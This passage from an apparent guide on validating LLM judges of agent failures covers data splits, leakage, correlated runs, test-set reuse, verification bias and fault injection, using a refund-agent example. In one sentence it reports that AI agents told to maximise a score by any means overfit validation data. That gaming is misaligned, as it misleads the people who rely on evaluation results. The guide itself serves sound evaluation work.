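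This works best for choices that a program can repeat in every round, such as which examples to include. An engineer who has read all 40 runs can't forget them between rounds, so any rules the engineer writes may still be overfitted. Cross-validation is also a poor basis for the final figures. Roth found that a common way of calculating 95% intervals from cross-validation included the true value only 55% of the time. The company still needs a test set that it hasn't used for anything else.

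### The judge's data and the agent's data

The company also divides runs when it improves the agent, and this division is easy to confuse with the one for the judge. Engineers study some of the agent's failures and change its prompt or tools. They then need different runs to measure how often the changed agent fails.

Suppose the engineers study 30 bad refunds and find that the agent often accepted an old confirmation email as proof of eligibility. They add an instruction about such emails and send the agent the same 30 requests, and it fails on only 6. This result doesn't show how much the failure rate has fallen, because the engineers wrote the instruction with these requests in mind. Some of the improvement may also be chance, because an agent can behave differently each time. If the old agent failed on each of these requests only half the time, it would handle about 15 of the 30 correctly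 on a second attempt. To find out whether the failure rate has fallen from 1%, the company needs to test the agent on new requests typical of those its customers send.

The 30 requests are still useful for checking that an old problem hasn't returned. *AI Evals* recommends collecting confirmed failures in a set that developers run after each change to the application. But the failure rate on such a set doesn't estimate the failure rate in use, and Husain advises calculating error rates only on unseen data.

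The records of the 30 original runs still show refunds without a check, so they can also serve as training or development runs for the judge. They are less suitable for the test set because the judge's recall will probably be lower on the failures that remain after the fix than on the original ones.

| Set | Who labels it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's training set | People | Provide examples for the prompt |
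| Judge's development set | People | Revise the judge and choose its threshold |
| Judge's test set | People | Measure recall and the false positive rate |
| Agent's debugging runs | People, often with a judge's help | Find and fix the causes of failures |
| Release evaluation set | The judge | Estimate the new agent's failure rate |

### How information leaks between sets

Two sets can share information even when no run appears in both. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. It usually makes a model look better than it is. They found reports of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 scientific fields. By mid-2024, according to Roth, their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Correcting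 leakage can overturn a paper's main conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a far older method. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models did not do substantially better.

The same problems can affect a judge.

| Source of leakage | Refund example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one task | The agent handles the same request eight times, and five of the runs go to development and three to testing | Keep all runs of a task in one set |
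| Shared templates | A script creates 40 requests by changing the product and price in one letter | Keep all requests from a template in one set |
| Near-duplicates | A language model rewrites 20 real failures in different words, and the company divides the enlarged collection | Divide the runs first, and don't let rewritten versions cross between sets |
| The same user | One customer tells the same story in three refund requests | Keep all of a customer's runs in one set |
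| Later data informing earlier decisions | An example in the prompt shows a trick that customers first used in August, but the test runs are from July | Test on runs that are later than those used to build the judge |
| A rubric written after reading test runs | The expert notices expired vouchers in four test runs and adds a rule about vouchers | Fix the rubric before anyone reads the test runs |
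| The answer in the record | The payment system later adds "reversed by finance" to bad refunds, and the judge sees it | Remove information added after the run |

The last problem is similar to one that Kapoor and Narayanan describe in a study on predicting high blood pressure. The model's inputs included whether the patient was taking drugs for high blood pressure, which made the prediction trivial.

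Leaving out difficult cases can also inflate a result. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research on autism in which excluding borderline patients made the test unrepresentative and probably too easy. If the refund company removes every run that made its reviewers hesitate, it will test the judge only on easier runs.

Some kinds of leakage matter more than others. When Roth added copies of test rows to the training data, all six algorithms scored better, and those most able to memorise individual cases generally gained the most. A judge with a near-copy of a test run in its prompt has a similar advantage, because it can match the two runs without applying the refund policy. Preparing training and test data together, for example by putting them on a common scale, had almost no effect on average in Roth's experiments, but it can be serious in individual cases. The error in one of the civil war studies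 was that the researchers had filled in missing values for both sets together.

### Splitting by group and by time

Splitting the data by group instead of by run prevents much of this leakage. The company labels each run with its task or customer, randomly assigns each whole group to one of the three sets, and checks that each set has enough failures. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, includes similar advice to keep all samples from one patient together. The sample code in *Validate Evaluator* balances passes and failures but assigns each run separately. If a developer uses it on repeated runs of the same tasks, most tasks will probably end up in more than one set.

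Runs can be linked in several ways. One customer may have sent requests of types A and B, and another may have sent types B and C. Keeping every linked run together could put almost the whole collection in one set, so the company has to decide which links matter. Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. A company that will use its judge on new customers with familiar requests should keep each customer's runs in one set, but common types of request can appear in every set. If it also expects new types of request, it should keep each type in one set too.

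Splitting the runs by time shows how well the judge handles changes that happen after it is built. The company could use runs from before July for training and development, test the judge on runs from July, and use it in August. If some customers appear on both sides of the boundary, the company can leave their later runs out of the test set. With a random split, July's runs would be in all three sets, so the test wouldn't show whether the judge does worse on later requests. On 14 data sets with genuine dates, Roth found that ignoring time order raised the area under the ROC curve by an average of 0.023. The effect was close to zero where the data changed little over time. However, if the judge scores lower in July, the company can't tell from the score alone whether the cause is overfitting or a real change in the requests.

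### Why 400 runs can be worth only 89

Keeping related runs in one set prevents leakage, but the exact intervals still assume that the runs are independent. Suppose a test set includes 400 clean runs, eight for each of 50 tasks. If the wording of a request leads the judge to flag one run by mistake, the judge will probably flag other runs of that task too.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how similar the results within a group are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for agents as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. For the refund judge's mistakes, the correlation is 0 if a mistake on one run makes a mistake on the same task's other runs no more or less likely, and 1 if the judge is either right on all eight runs of a task or wrong on all eight.

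Let *σ*² be the variance of a single result, *m* the number of runs per task and *k* the number of independent tasks. The sum of the results for one task has a variance of *mσ*² + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρσ*², where the second term comes from the correlation between pairs of runs. The average over all *km* runs therefore has the variance

*σ*² / (*km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

The part in square brackets is the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes the formula from work on surveys by the statistician Kish. With eight runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5, so the 400 runs give as much information as about 89 independent runs (400 / 4.5).

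If the judge raised 8 false alarms on the 400 runs, treating the runs as independent would give an interval of 0.9% to 3.9% for the false positive rate. With 2 false alarms in 89 independent runs, about the same rate, the interval would be 0.3% to 8%.

More runs of the same 50 tasks would hardly help. If the correlation between runs of the same task were 0.5, they could never be worth more than 50 / 0.5 = 100 independent runs. With a correlation of 1, they would be worth only 50, because the runs of each task would count as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. Attempting 400 different tasks once each would be worth 400 independent runs if the tasks were independent.

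The estimate of recall can lose even more precision, because only failures count towards it. Suppose the 20 failures in a test set come from five tasks with four failures each. With the same correlation, the design effect is 2.5, so the 20 failures provide only as much information as eight independent ones. If the judge catches 7 of 8 independent failures, the confidence interval for recall is 47% to nearly 100%.

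The company has to estimate the correlation from the judge's own verdicts on repeated tasks, and the estimate will be rough when mistakes are rare. It can't take the correlation from a study of how consistently agents perform, because the judge's mistakes may follow a different pattern. The correlation also depends on how runs are grouped. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) groups runs by the agent's configuration and calculates correlations separately for each task. It warns that pooling the tasks would count differences between them as differences between configurations.

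Another method avoids choosing a value for the correlation. The company draws tasks at random from the test set, with replacement, and keeps all the runs of each task it draws. It recalculates the error rates, repeats the process a few thousand times, and uses the spread of the results to set an interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, provides this method for repeated answers to the same question. The code in *Validate Evaluator* draws individual runs instead, so its intervals will usually be too narrow when tasks are run more than once.

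These corrections become unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups for the standard formulas. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that these formulas fail on small evaluation sets, where a Bayesian model that includes the grouping does better. A company that hasn't yet labelled its test set can avoid the problem more simply by labelling one run from each of many different tasks.

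## How repeated use spoils a test set

A test score is no longer an unbiased measurement once the refund company uses it to revise the judge or choose between judges, because the version that finally passes may have passed only by chance on those particular runs.

### The best of 20 equal judges

Suppose the company writes 20 prompts, and every resulting judge has a true recall of 80%. The company will accept a judge that catches at least 45 of the 50 failures (90%) in its test set. Each judge has a 4.8% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.952²⁰, or 63%. The best of the 20 would catch 45 failures on average, so the company would typically report a recall of 90% for a judge whose true recall is 80%.

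*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the highest score tends to go to a prompt that the sample happened to favour, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

Real results wouldn't be independent, because all 20 judges read the same 50 failures, and their scores rise or fall together depending on how hard those failures happen to be. The shared failures and the similar prompts both make it less likely that at least one judge reaches 90%. The chance falls from 63% to about 33% if the correlation between the judges' scores is 0.5, and to about 18% if it is 0.8. If all 20 judges gave identical verdicts, the chance would be 4.8%, the same as for a single judge.

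### Comparisons fixed in advance

If the company writes all 20 prompts before testing any of them, it can correct for the number of attempts. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. To keep the total chance of a false success at 5%, the company therefore allows each judge one-twentieth of that, or 0.25%. A judge with a true recall of 80% has a 0.57% chance of catching at least 47 of 50 failures and a 0.13% chance of catching at least 48. The best of the 20 judges must therefore catch at least 48 to show that its recall is above 80%, compared with 45 for a judge tested alone.

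Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper about ranking entries in machine learning competitions, give a general form of the bound. For *k* judges chosen without reference to a test set of *n* failures, the chance that any measured recall is more than *ε* from its true value is at most

2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*).

To be 95% sure that every measured recall is within 5 percentage points of the truth, the company would need about 740 failures for one judge, 1,340 for 20 and 2,120 for 1,000. This number grows only with the logarithm of *k*, so additional comparisons require relatively few extra failures if the company fixes them in advance.

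### When each result shapes the next attempt

Most revision is adaptive, meaning that each result influences what the engineer tries next. Suppose a judge with a true recall of 80% catches 40 of the 50 failures in the test set, and an engineer tries 20 small changes to its prompt, one at a time. None of them affects the true recall, but each one makes the judge catch one more or one fewer test failure by chance. The best single change would raise the count to 41, but an engineer who has seen the results would combine the ten or so changes that seemed to help. If their effects added up, the new judge would catch all 50 test failures, while its true recall would still be 80%.

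The engineer has tested only 21 judges, but the test results determined which of 2²⁰ possible combinations, about a million, became the final prompt. The union bound has to cover every judge that the results could have led to. The company would now need about 3,500 failures for a margin of 5 points. With 50 failures, the margin would be 42 points.

More detailed results can spoil a test set faster. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if the earlier results fit in *b* bits, the chance of error in the next step rises by a factor of at most 2ᵇ. A yes-or-no result takes one bit, while a count of failures from 0 to 50 takes nearly six.

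Revising a judge after each result requires no stricter a pass mark than testing a fixed list of judges, provided the company tells the engineer only whether each judge passed and stops at the first pass. The engineer then reaches a fifth attempt only after four fails, so five attempts can involve only five possible judges. If the company goes on revising after a pass as well, every sequence of passes and fails may lead to a different judge, and five attempts could involve 31 possible judges. The table shows how many of 50 failures a judge must catch to establish a recall above 80%, with a 5% chance of error across all attempts.

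| Planned attempts | Fixed list, or stop at the first pass | Continue after either result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 47 | 48 |
| 10 | 48 | 50 |
| 12 | 48 | No count is high enough |

### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout that makes a test set reusable by revealing little about it. It compares the test set with data the engineer may inspect freely, here the refund company's development runs. It would check recall as follows.

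1. The company sets a threshold for the gap between the two sets, an amount of random noise, and a budget for the number of times the gap may exceed the threshold.
2. An engineer submits a judge, and a program calculates its recall on the development failures and on the test failures.
3. The program adds noise to the threshold and compares the gap with it.
4. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, the program returns the development recall. The engineer learns only that the test set roughly agrees.
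5. If the gap is above it, the program returns the test recall with some noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

Because of the noise, no answer depends much on any single test run. With high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen margin of the true value, however the engineer came up with the judges. The engineer can ask a very large number of questions as long as few of the judges overfit the development runs.

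This guarantee needs a very large test set. The paper's formula requires about 1.1 million failures to answer 20 questions within 10 points at 95% confidence with a budget of one. Fewer might be enough, because Dwork and colleagues chose simple proofs over the tightest possible figures. But with only 50 failures, each one changes recall by 2 points, and enough noise to hide a single failure would also hide most differences between judges.

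The Ladder is simpler. If an entry beats the competitor's previous best score by a set margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score stays close to the best true score so far, with an error that grows very slowly with the number of submissions. With ordinary scores, the worst-case error grows with the square root of that number. The Ladder gives no estimate for entries that don't improve on the best.

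Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a version that returns only "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, their margin of error is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so with 50 items these margins would be 24 and 47 points.

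*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reveals only whether a new version replaces the old one and requires stronger evidence after each round and each replacement. Suppose the refund company tests one new judge per round, allows a total error of 5% and assigns half of each round's share to the decision to replace. In the first round, the new judge must catch at least 8 failures that the old one missed, while still catching every failure the old one caught. In the 20th round, after three replacements, it must catch at least 29 that the old one missed. A judge with 80% recall misses only 10 of 50 failures, so by then the company could not accept a successor. On evaluation sets of 2,000 and 10,000 items, the method reduced the share of false replacements from as much as 20.7% to zero.

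### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up

These guarantees cover the worst case, and results in practice have often been much better. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Overfitting to the old test set would have made the later gains smaller on the new one. The paper attributes the lower scores to slightly harder images.

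*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) covers more than a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform. Competitors checked their progress repeatedly against a public ranking, but a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing the two rankings, the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have proposed several reasons why test sets can withstand repeated use. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity between models, which has the same effect as the correlation between the 20 judges. It also cites evidence that test sets with many possible answers are harder to overfit. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful methods can usually be described in a few words, which leaves little room for details of the test set. They had AI agents develop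 models for eight tasks, then gave other agents a summary of at most 32 tokens and no access to the validation data. The second group's results largely matched the first group's. But when agents could see the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was over 10% better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

Only part of this reassurance applies to a judge for rare failures. Twenty prompts for one model probably produce very similar judges, which helps, but each judge has only two possible answers, which does not. The size of the test set matters more. The highest-scoring of 20 equally good, independent judges would score about 10 points above its true recall on a test set with 50 failures, but only about 1 point above it with 5,000. The ImageNet result is also mainly about how models rank. A company choosing between two judges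 could rely on a ranking that holds up, but a rule that requires 90% recall depends on the score itself, and the ImageNet scores fell.

### Automatic optimisers on small sets

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far automatic prompt optimisation inflates scores. Language models rewrote their own instructions for classification and maths problems, producing four new versions per round. A program scored the versions on one small set and kept the best if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items not used for selection, to estimate their true accuracy. After more than ten rounds, the selection score exceeded the true accuracy by an average of 13.6 points with 16 selection items, 7.2 points with 64, and 1.7 points with 256.

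The inflation is hardest to notice when there is little room for real improvement. When loops with 16 items started from an instruction that was already good, the reported gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on the 600 items fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second. When GEPA, a widely used optimiser that uses failures to rewrite prompts, started from its own best prompts with 16 validation items, the reported gains were 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

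Some gains from prompt optimisation are real, but others could be due to chance. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) estimates how much GEPA would appear to gain on 100 validation items if its candidates were no better than the original prompt. On one task, the best of nine such candidates would typically seem 2.6 points better, but GEPA gained only 1.3. On another, chance would produce a gain above 4.9 points only 5% of the time. GEPA gained 6.0 points on that task's validation items and 4.4 on separate test data.

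None of these experiments involved judges, and there is less published evidence on judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a judge of code quality matched the human score exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. The full set includes the original 15, so if the judge still matched 80% of those, it matched only about 41% of the other 39. A language model had labelled those 39, so some of the gap may come from the labels.

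*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) follows a safer procedure. The researchers labelled 540 answers to tune a judge's prompt and another 108 to check it. They then compared five combinations of model and reasoning effort on both sets and chose Kimi K3. If the scores on the 108 answers influenced that choice, Kimi K3's score on them may be a few points too high. Measuring the difference would require another set of labelled answers.

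Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, avoid reusing a test set by using a stream of conversations. One of their optimisers scores 12 new rubrics and the current prompt on the same small batch, then keeps the best, which risks the winner's curse. They then use the chosen prompt on later conversations that the optimiser hasn't seen, so a lucky choice doesn't distort the reported error. In their experiments, they assume a reliable human score for every conversation, which few companies could afford.

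### Releases, incidents and regression tests

A test set can also become less reliable gradually, over months of releases. Suppose the company sends the same 10,000 requests to each new version of the agent. When a version is blocked, the engineers learn that their latest changes did badly on those requests, and when it passes, they keep the changes. After several releases, they have chosen the agent's instructions partly by their effect on those requests, even if nobody has read any of the runs. The company can avoid this by using new requests for each release.

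Engineers learn much more from an incident than from a release gate's pass or block. Suppose the agent refunds a customer because it mistakes a forwarded courier email for proof of eligibility. The company adds the request to its regression tests, which rerun old failures after each change, and the engineers revise the agent until it handles the request correctly. The request has become development data for the agent, like the 30 bad refunds in the earlier example. If the judge missed the bad refund and an engineer adds a rule about courier emails to the judge's prompt, the original run becomes development data for the judge.

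Regression tests are useful for the judge too, because a prompt change that corrects known failures can make the judge fail on cases it previously handled well, as Kleinkop and colleagues point out. But the company should report regression results separately from test set results. A regression set grows with every incident, and the agent should pass nearly all of it, whereas a test set has to remain representative of the failures the judge will encounter. If the company added incidents to the test set that it discovered because the judge had missed them, recall would look too low at first, and too high after someone revised the judge to catch them.

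### Rules for access, records and replacement

Wahi's rules for automatic optimisation are a reasonable starting point. The program splits the cases once and keeps the split for the whole project. The models that diagnose failures and rewrite prompts never see the held-out cases, and after each round the program extracts only the overall pass rate from them. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 tuning cases and 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases, which suggests that the improvement was real. Most of the other held-out sets had four to eight cases, so a single case moved the pass rate by 12 to 25 points. Wahi doesn't use a held-out set for suites with fewer than 20 cases.

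Software should enforce these limits. Bertran and colleagues kept the validation examples out of the agents' workspace and gave the agents access only through a program that returned a score or a single bit. A company can likewise store its test runs where neither the engineers nor their coding agents can open them.

The company should log each use, recording the date, the exact version of the judge, who requested it, what they learned and what the company then decided. It should count uses across all its teams. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds, and five teams that share their findings are like one competitor with five accounts.

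The log then determines what the company can still do with the set.

| What happened | What the runs can still be used for |
|---|---|
| One frozen judge took the test, and nobody revised it | Reporting that judge's error rates |
| A judge failed, and the engineer learned only that | Another attempt, within the number planned at the start |
| The company picked the best of several judges by test score | Development only; the chosen judge needs new runs |
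| Someone read the misjudged runs and revised the prompt | Development only |
| The planned number of attempts ran out | Development only |

For example, the company might allow five attempts, require a judge to catch 47 of 50 failures, reveal only pass or fail, and stop at the first pass. If the fourth judge catches 47, the company has good evidence that that judge's recall is above 80%. But the measured 94% is probably too high, because any of the three earlier judges could have passed first with better luck. To report the judge's recall, the company needs to measure it on runs it didn't use to choose the judge. Kaggle handles this by keeping part of its test data for a final ranking. Hu and Tang found that testing on 64 unused items removed the average bias from their loops' reported gains and reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still about as large as a typical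 gain.

Replacing the failures in a used test set takes a lot of work. If 1% of runs fail, the company would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen runs to find another 50 failures.

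## Collecting and labelling enough failures

At a 1% failure rate, the company would have to read 5,000 random runs on average to find 50 failures, which would take about 250 hours at three minutes a run. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 50, it should plan to read about 6,200. There are faster ways to find or make failures, but each one changes which failures the company collects, and therefore what a judge's recall on them measures.

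### Why recall looks perfect on flagged runs

Reading the 288 runs that the refund judge flagged takes only about 14 hours and turns up 90 failures. The company can use these as examples in the judge's prompt, but not to measure what share of failures the judge catches. The judge's recall on them is 100% because the company read only runs that the judge had flagged. The 10 failures it missed are among the 9,712 runs that nobody read. The false positive rate also wrongly appears to be 100%, because every clean run among the 288 is a false alarm.

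Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors mostly confirm a diagnosis in patients who have already tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and biopsies on 75 of those find cancer in 50. Biopsies on 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans find cancer in 5. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But only 10% of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, compared with 75% of those with abnormal scans. Scaled up to everyone scanned, there are probably about 50 cancers in the normal group and 67 in the abnormal group, so the corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

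### Sampling the runs that the judge passed

The refund company can make the same correction by labelling a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. Suppose it labels 500 of the 9,712. Each of the 500 represents about 19 runs, so if one is a failure, the judge probably missed about 19 in total, and its estimated recall is 90 / (90 + 19), or 82%. If none is a failure, the estimate is 100%, but by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of the passed runs (about 58) could still be failures, so recall could be as low as 61%.

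The judge actually missed 10 failures. The table shows how often a sample of 500 would contain some of them.

| Failures among the 500 runs | Chance | Estimated missed failures | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 32% | 19 | 82% |
| 2 | 8% | 39 | 70% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 58 or more | 61% or less |

No possible result gives an estimate equal to the true recall of 90%. A single run changes the estimate by 12 to 18 points, and even if the sample contains one failure, the exact interval for recall is about 46% to 99%.

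Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical studies. They cite a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% sensitivity after correcting for verification bias. The researchers had found no missed cases among the patients they checked, but a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. In simulations of 5,000 patients with 10% of diagnoses confirmed, the corrected area under the ROC curve was about as uncertain as in a study of 100 patients with every diagnosis confirmed.

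Lawyers face a similar problem when they search millions of documents for the few that matter to a case. Webber (2012) points out in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that people who evaluate their own search have an incentive to check few of the rejected documents, because a small sample is less likely to reveal a relevant document they missed. If the refund company labelled only 100 unflagged runs, it would have a 90% chance of finding no failures and could report perfect recall.

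Webber recommends a Bayesian interval for recall. A program draws many plausible totals of relevant documents for each part of the collection, based on the sample. It calculates recall for each draw and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. For the refund judge, with no failures among the 500 unflagged runs, this range would be from about two thirds to 100%. The usual formula based on standard errors can give impossible results, such as an upper limit of 107% for the recall of one search in a 2009 competition.

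Webber also found that putting about 80% of the labels into the rejected part gave close to the narrowest interval for recall across a range of searches. That leaves fewer labels for estimating precision. The refund company has time to read all 288 flagged runs, so it would know precision on this batch exactly.

Reading flagged runs first saves very little labelling if the company wants a precise figure for recall. Recall depends mainly on the number of missed failures, and reading flagged runs doesn't make those any less rare among the unflagged ones. Labelling 5,000 of the 10,000 runs at random would estimate the batch's recall with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A company that had read all 288 flagged runs would still need to label about 4,600 unflagged ones to match that precision.

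### Stratified samples and inverse-probability weights

If the company has some idea of where the missed failures are, it can do better with stratified sampling, which divides the runs into groups (strata) and samples each at its own rate. Suppose the judge returns a score, and 712 of the unflagged runs scored just below the threshold. Those 712 contain eight of the missed failures, and the other 9,000 contain two. The company labels 200 runs from the first group and 300 from the second.

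A borderline run then has a 200 in 712 chance of selection, or 28%, and a low-scoring run has a 1 in 30 chance. To correct for this, the company weights each labelled run by the inverse of its probability. A failure among the borderline runs counts as about 3.6 failures, and one among the low-scoring runs counts as 30. Flagged runs have a weight of 1, because the company read them all. If *πᵢ* is the probability of selecting run *i*, the estimate is

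recall = (sum of 1/*πᵢ* over labelled failures that the judge flagged) / (sum of 1/*πᵢ* over all labelled failures).

*Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) gives this formula for medical tests and the matching one for clean cases.

With 500 labels spread evenly over the unflagged runs, the estimated number of missed failures would typically be off by about 14. With the two strata, it would be off by about 9, and an even sample would need about 1,100 labels to match that. To match the precision of 5,000 random labels, the company would need about 2,400 labels in total with stratification, including those for the flagged runs. The gain depends on how well the scores separate out the missed failures. If eight of the ten were among the low-scoring runs, the estimate from the same 500 stratified labels would be off by about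 15, slightly worse than with an even sample. Because of the weights, it would still be right on average.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a similar gain from a simulation using a language model to classify notes of meetings with firms. Drawing 60 cases from each of ten bands of predicted probability, instead of sampling at random, reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Strata can also show where a judge is weak. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a judge's error rates separately in each stratum, because a single pair of rates can hide large differences between easy and difficult cases.

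The correction works only if every run has some chance of being selected and the company knows that chance. Suppose a reviewer adds 20 unflagged runs because the customers complained. Complaints are more common after failures, so treating these runs as part of the random sample would make the judge look worse than it is. The company can avoid this by putting all runs with complaints into their own stratum and sampling it at a known rate. It can do the same with runs flagged by other sources, such as a simple rule or a second judge. In the legal search competitions that Webber analysed, the organisers used the overlaps between the teams' results as strata.

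A small test set is much easier to build when the labels already exist. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) reduces a large benchmark of payments, some of them money laundering, to a size that language models can process affordably. It keeps every illicit payment, adds twice as many legitimate ones from four strata, and weights those by the inverse of their sampling probability. Recall on the small set is then exactly the same as on the full benchmark. The refund company can't copy this method, because it would first have to know which of its 10,000 runs are failures.

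### Injecting faults into clean runs

Engineers can also create failures by editing clean runs. For example, removing the eligibility check produces a failure with a known cause, so an expert doesn't need to label it.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges this way on a simulated support desk that closely resembles the refund example. The agent has seven tools and must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and make only supported claims in its reply. A fixed script produces correct runs. To inject a fault, a program changes one step and replays the tool calls so the results match the changed call. The refund tool pays out even if the agent skipped the eligibility check, much as a real payment system would.

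The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 runs with one fault each, 50 for each of six fault types. Five judges labelled all 400 runs. The first is a program with eight fixed rules. The second is Qwen2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, which saw only the customer's request and the final reply. The other three judges saw every step, with an instruction to check each one. One used Qwen2.5 again, one used Llama 3.1, a smaller model with 8 billion parameters, and one took a majority vote of three answers from Qwen2.5. The table shows the share of each type of run that the judges flagged.

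| Type of run | Reply changed? | Rules | Qwen, reply only | Qwen, every step | Llama, every step | Qwen, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0% | 34% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 100% | 34% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 100% | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
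| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stops too early | Yes | 100% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 90% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% | 18% | 100% | 16% |
| Clean run | – | 0% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 1% |

The first four faults don't change the reply, so a judge that reads only the request and reply can't detect them. Its recall on these faults is still between 34% and 76%, because it flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the clean runs they came from.

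The four recall figures differ because the failure types occur in different kinds of request. This judge flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs in which the agent paid a refund, but only 10 of the 66 in which the agent escalated the case. Missing eligibility checks and wrong amounts occur only in runs with a refund, which the judge tends to flag even when they are clean. The other two types occur in every kind of request, so the judge's recall is lower for them.

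### Paired discrimination

Mohammadi compares each faulty run with its clean parent, the correct run into which the program injected the fault. Paired discrimination is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. It is 1 if the judge flags every faulty run and no parent, and 0 if it flags faulty runs and parents at the same rate.

Youden's J also subtracts a false positive rate from recall, but here it would wrongly suggest that the reply-only judge can partly detect missing eligibility checks. The judge has a recall of 74% for this fault and flags 33% of all clean runs, which gives a J of 0.41. J is this high because all the faulty runs are refunds, while most of the 100 clean runs are escalations, which the judge rarely flags. Comparing each faulty run with its own parent removes this difference and gives a paired discrimination of 0.

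Across all fault types, paired discrimination was 0.16 for the reply-only judge, 0.83 for Qwen with every step, 0.81 for the majority vote and 0.60 for the rules. These averages cover the 251 faults whose parents were among the 100 clean runs. Llama scored −0.01, even though it had the highest recall of the five judges. It caught 99% of the faults because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

With a newer version of the software that runs the model, the reply-only judge's recall on the four types of hidden fault also fell from 34–76% to 20–26%, although nothing relevant to detecting them had changed. Its paired discrimination was still zero.

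Even when Qwen could see every step, it did better on hidden faults if it was also told to check each step. In Mohammadi's test, its paired discrimination on the four hidden faults was 0.69 when it was asked to judge only the reply and 1 when it was told to check each step.

The step-checking Qwen judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. Mohammadi considers 100 runs too few to certify a production gate, because the exact interval for the false positive rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of runs were failures, the judge's precision could be from 55% to 100%. At the refund company's failure rate of 1%, it could be as low as 19%.

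The invented promises show how much a test can depend on a few templates. The 50 faults use only four sentences. The step-checking judge caught all 8 faults that used the sentence about an apology voucher, but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three. Its recall of 18% therefore mostly reflects how often the voucher sentence came up. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge went through every step, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

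### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Software testers have planted known defects in programs for half a century, and they have long debated whether a tool that finds planted defects will also find real ones. In Mohammadi's small comparison for agents, Qwen2.5 acted as the support agent in 60 runs, and rules and a check of the outcome found 13 failures. In all 13, the agent stopped too early, but these checks couldn't detect when the agent used the wrong tool or invented a promise.

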